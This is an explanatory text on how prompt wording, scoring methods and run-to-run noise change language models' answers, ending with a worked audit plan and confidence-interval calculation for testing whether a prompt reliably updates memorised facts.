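Wording also affects whether a model follows the prompt or its memory. In an experiment by Yu, Merullo and Pavlick, a false statement about a country's capital precedes the question. Fouilhé and colleagues repeated the experiment with 31 open-weight models and five ways of asking. One was an ordinary question, and the other four were unfinished sentences, including "The capital of Poland is", "I learned that the capital of Poland is" and "Of course, the capital of Poland is".

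The table shows the share of cases in which two models preferred the memorised capital to the false one. Only these two answers counted, so this share equals the memorization ratio.

| Model | Ordinary question | "Of course, the capital of … is" |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.0% | 95.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.1% | 95.2% |

Qwen3-14B appears to follow the prompt almost always when tested with only the ordinary question, but almost never when tested with only the last wording. The difference between the most and least favourable wordings was 7 to 16 points for the old GPT-2 models, 90 points for the largest Pythia model, and at least 67 points for the most sensitive model in each newer group.

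These wordings are not equivalent requests, however. "Of course" normally introduces something everyone knows, so the real capital is a reasonable continuation. "I learned that" suggests recent information, and in the Pythia models it favoured the false capital. The 95-point difference therefore shows how strongly a phrase can indicate which source to use, and overstates the effect of a neutral paraphrase. Prompt writers have good reason to avoid phrases such as "as everyone knows" near a question whose answer has changed.

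Further training had opposite effects in different model families, and individual comparisons varied much more than the averages given earlier. On questions about who wrote a book, further training lowered the share of memorised answers by 59.8 percentage points in Qwen3-8B and raised it by 61.6 points in the instruction-trained 8-billion-parameter Ministral-3.

Coherent evidence helped most reliably. When a fluent passage of about 120 tokens replaced the single false statement, all 31 models gave the prompt's answer more often. The median rise was 19 percentage points, and Qwen3-Base-8B went from 39% to 97%. Repetition also helped in the Pythia models, the only ones Fouilhé and colleagues tested this way. When the prompt stated the false capital twice, Pythia models of every size preferred it at least 85% of the time.

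The experiment used plain text without the chat format that instruction-trained models normally receive. When the models wrote their own answers, they could produce only ten tokens, which left reasoning models no room to reason. The results are a reason not to rely on one wording, but they can't be used to predict how often a current chat model will keep its old answer.

### Prompt sensitivity in recent models

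Better models still have this problem. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) made small changes to the questions in six multiple-choice tests. The table shows the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, from the most harmful change of each kind, averaged over the tests.

| Change to the prompt | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Typos, missing words or odd spacing | 6.5 | 9.3 |
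| Extra characters before and after the text | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| Added text, such as a persona | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| Paraphrase | 0.4 | 5.7 |

GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning. Written reasoning only slightly reduced Claude Opus 4.5's average loss on the most harmful word-level changes, from 2.8 points to 2.4. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tested a different task, scoring videos of robots, and found that reasoning made GPT-5.1 less sensitive to wording but Claude Sonnet 4.6 more sensitive.

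Romanou and colleagues attribute about half of the variation in most open-weight models' results, and more than a quarter in the commercial models' results, to changes in the prompt. These shares are upper limits because they ran each prompt only once, so the shares also include any variation between runs of the same prompt.

Average accuracy can stay almost the same while many individual answers change. *Same Question, Different Answers* graded GPT-3.5's answers to a set of short factual questions as right, wrong or not attempted, then compared the outcome for each question's original wording with the most common outcome across several paraphrases. The two differed for 21.8% of the questions, but accuracy fell by only 2.3 points, from 9.1% to 6.8%. With so few right answers, at least a quarter of the changes must have been between a wrong answer and no answer, which doesn't affect accuracy.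 A few of the paraphrases may have changed the meaning, since human checkers accepted 92% to 98% of them.

There may be no single wording that works best for every question. In *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, Sadrieh (2026) found that an average of 54% of the variation in results for individual examples came from the combination of wording and example. Different wordings helped with different examples, so choosing the wording that works best on average removes only part of the variation.

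### How much of it comes from scoring

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of models' apparent sensitivity to prompts comes from how researchers score answers. They tested seven models with 12 prompt templates. On one set of science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% when the scorer compared the probabilities of the answer options. When another model judged the written answers, the standard deviation across templates was about half a percentage point. The ranking of four open-weight models also varied much less, with the average correlation between templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92.

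A scorer that doesn't fit the prompt can make accuracy appear to collapse. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, asked five small models to reason before choosing an option, but kept a scorer that read only the first character of the response. Measured accuracy fell by 72% to 88% in relative terms. A program that searched the same responses for the final answer recovered 93.8% of the loss on average.

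Scoring doesn't explain all of the variation between prompts, though. Hua and colleagues had people judge answers to 300 questions, each asked with 12 templates. For 27% of the questions, at least one template changed whether the answer was judged right. Karmakar and Chatterjee still found large differences when they left out the reasoning prompt. On film reviews, the best and worst of four prompts were 8.4 points apart for Phi-4-mini and 50.0 points apart for Mistral-7B. Using a model as a judge adds further variation, because its verdicts can depend on the wording of the grading prompt (*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2026).

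Rewording a prompt does not always change a model's answers. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) reworded 262 questions about which of several things to attend to first, ran each version four times, and found no reliable change in the choices of four models. The result covers only the paraphrases tested, but it shows that developers should measure the effect in the system they are using instead of assuming a typical size.

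### An audit for an updating prompt

An audit repeats the updating test under conditions that should not matter and measures how much the results change. A reasonable version for a system with demonstrations uses 300 questions with memorised answers and contradicting passages:

1. Write five versions of each question. Ask someone to check that they have the same answer, and include a few typos if users will type their own questions.
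2. Prepare three arrangements of the demonstrations. Draw new examples for each, but keep the same mix of relevant and irrelevant updates, and shuffle them.
3. Run every version of the questions with every arrangement. This takes 5 × 3 × 300 = 4,500 calls.
4. Choose one arrangement and run its five versions twice more, which adds 3,000 calls. This shows how much answers change when nothing in the prompt does.
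5. Score everything with the same program, then check a sample of the "other" answers for each version for formatting problems.

The 7,500 calls cost about $72 at 1,200 tokens per prompt and $8 per million input tokens, plus a small amount for the answers. If the prompt has no demonstrations, the three arrangements can be different orders of the retrieved passages. Questions unrelated to the update need to be tested in the same way, because a new wording may change the drawdown without changing the update share.

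Five versions are a compromise, since more would reveal more changes. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that models were still producing new answers when it added a fifth paraphrase. Three runs of the same prompt have some support from *The Instability of Safety* (2025), although it measured whether Llama-3.1-8B refused harmful requests, and factual answers may need fewer or more runs. In that study, one response matched the majority of 20 responses 92.5% of the time, and it took three responses to reach 95%.

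Suppose that, in one arrangement, the five versions give these results:

| Version | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions updated, out of 300 | 276 | 270 | 273 | 252 | 279 |
| Update share | 92% | 90% | 91% | 84% | 93% |

The average is 90%, with a range from 84% to 93%. It is also useful to report how many answers update in every version and how many in at least one, because the average doesn't show this. If 234 answers (78%) update in every version and 291 (97%) in at least one, the system can update nearly every answer but does so reliably for fewer than four in five.

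The confidence interval has to take account of the repeated questions. There are 1,500 answers, and treating them as independent would give a 95% margin of 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,500), or 1.5 points. That is too small, because a question that updates in one version will probably update in the others. The right unit is the question:

1. For each question, calculate the share of its five versions that updated. Suppose 234 questions score 1, 25 score 0.8, 20 score 0.6, 8 score 0.4, 4 score 0.2 and 9 score 0.
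2. Calculate the mean and standard deviation of these 300 scores. They are 0.90 and 0.229.
3. Divide the standard deviation by √300 to get the standard error, 0.0132.
4. Multiply by 1.96. The margin is 2.6 points, so the interval runs from 87.4% to 92.6%.

If several questions share a passage or subject, they should be resampled together as a group. A bootstrap draws a new sample of groups at random, with replacement, a few thousand times and calculates the average each time. The middle 95% of those averages is the 95% confidence interval.

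This interval accounts for variation in the choice of questions but not in the choice of wordings. The five update shares have a standard deviation of 3.5 points. As a rough check, treating them as a random sample of possible wordings gives a margin of about 4.4 points for their average. The share for a single new wording could differ from that average by more than 4.4 points.

Two versions are easiest to compare on the same questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends this approach because it removes much of the noise. Suppose 33 answers update only in version 5, while 6 update only in version 4. The difference is 27 answers, or 9 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 4 points. If two runs of version 5 differ on only 6 questions, random variation between runs explains few of the 39 changes between the versions.

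The developer should set the required update share before looking at the results and compare it with the lower end of the interval. *Measuring the Microtask Eligibility Gap* (2026) uses this rule to avoid passing a model because of a lucky score. If the requirement is 85%, the average passes because the lower end of its interval is 87.4%, but version 4 fails.

If users write the questions, some will phrase them like version 4, so the prompt needs more work. If the five versions were instead different instructions written by the developer, the developer could drop version 4 and keep version 5. Version 5's 93% may be partly luck, however, because it was the highest of five scores, so the reported figure should come from a new set of questions.
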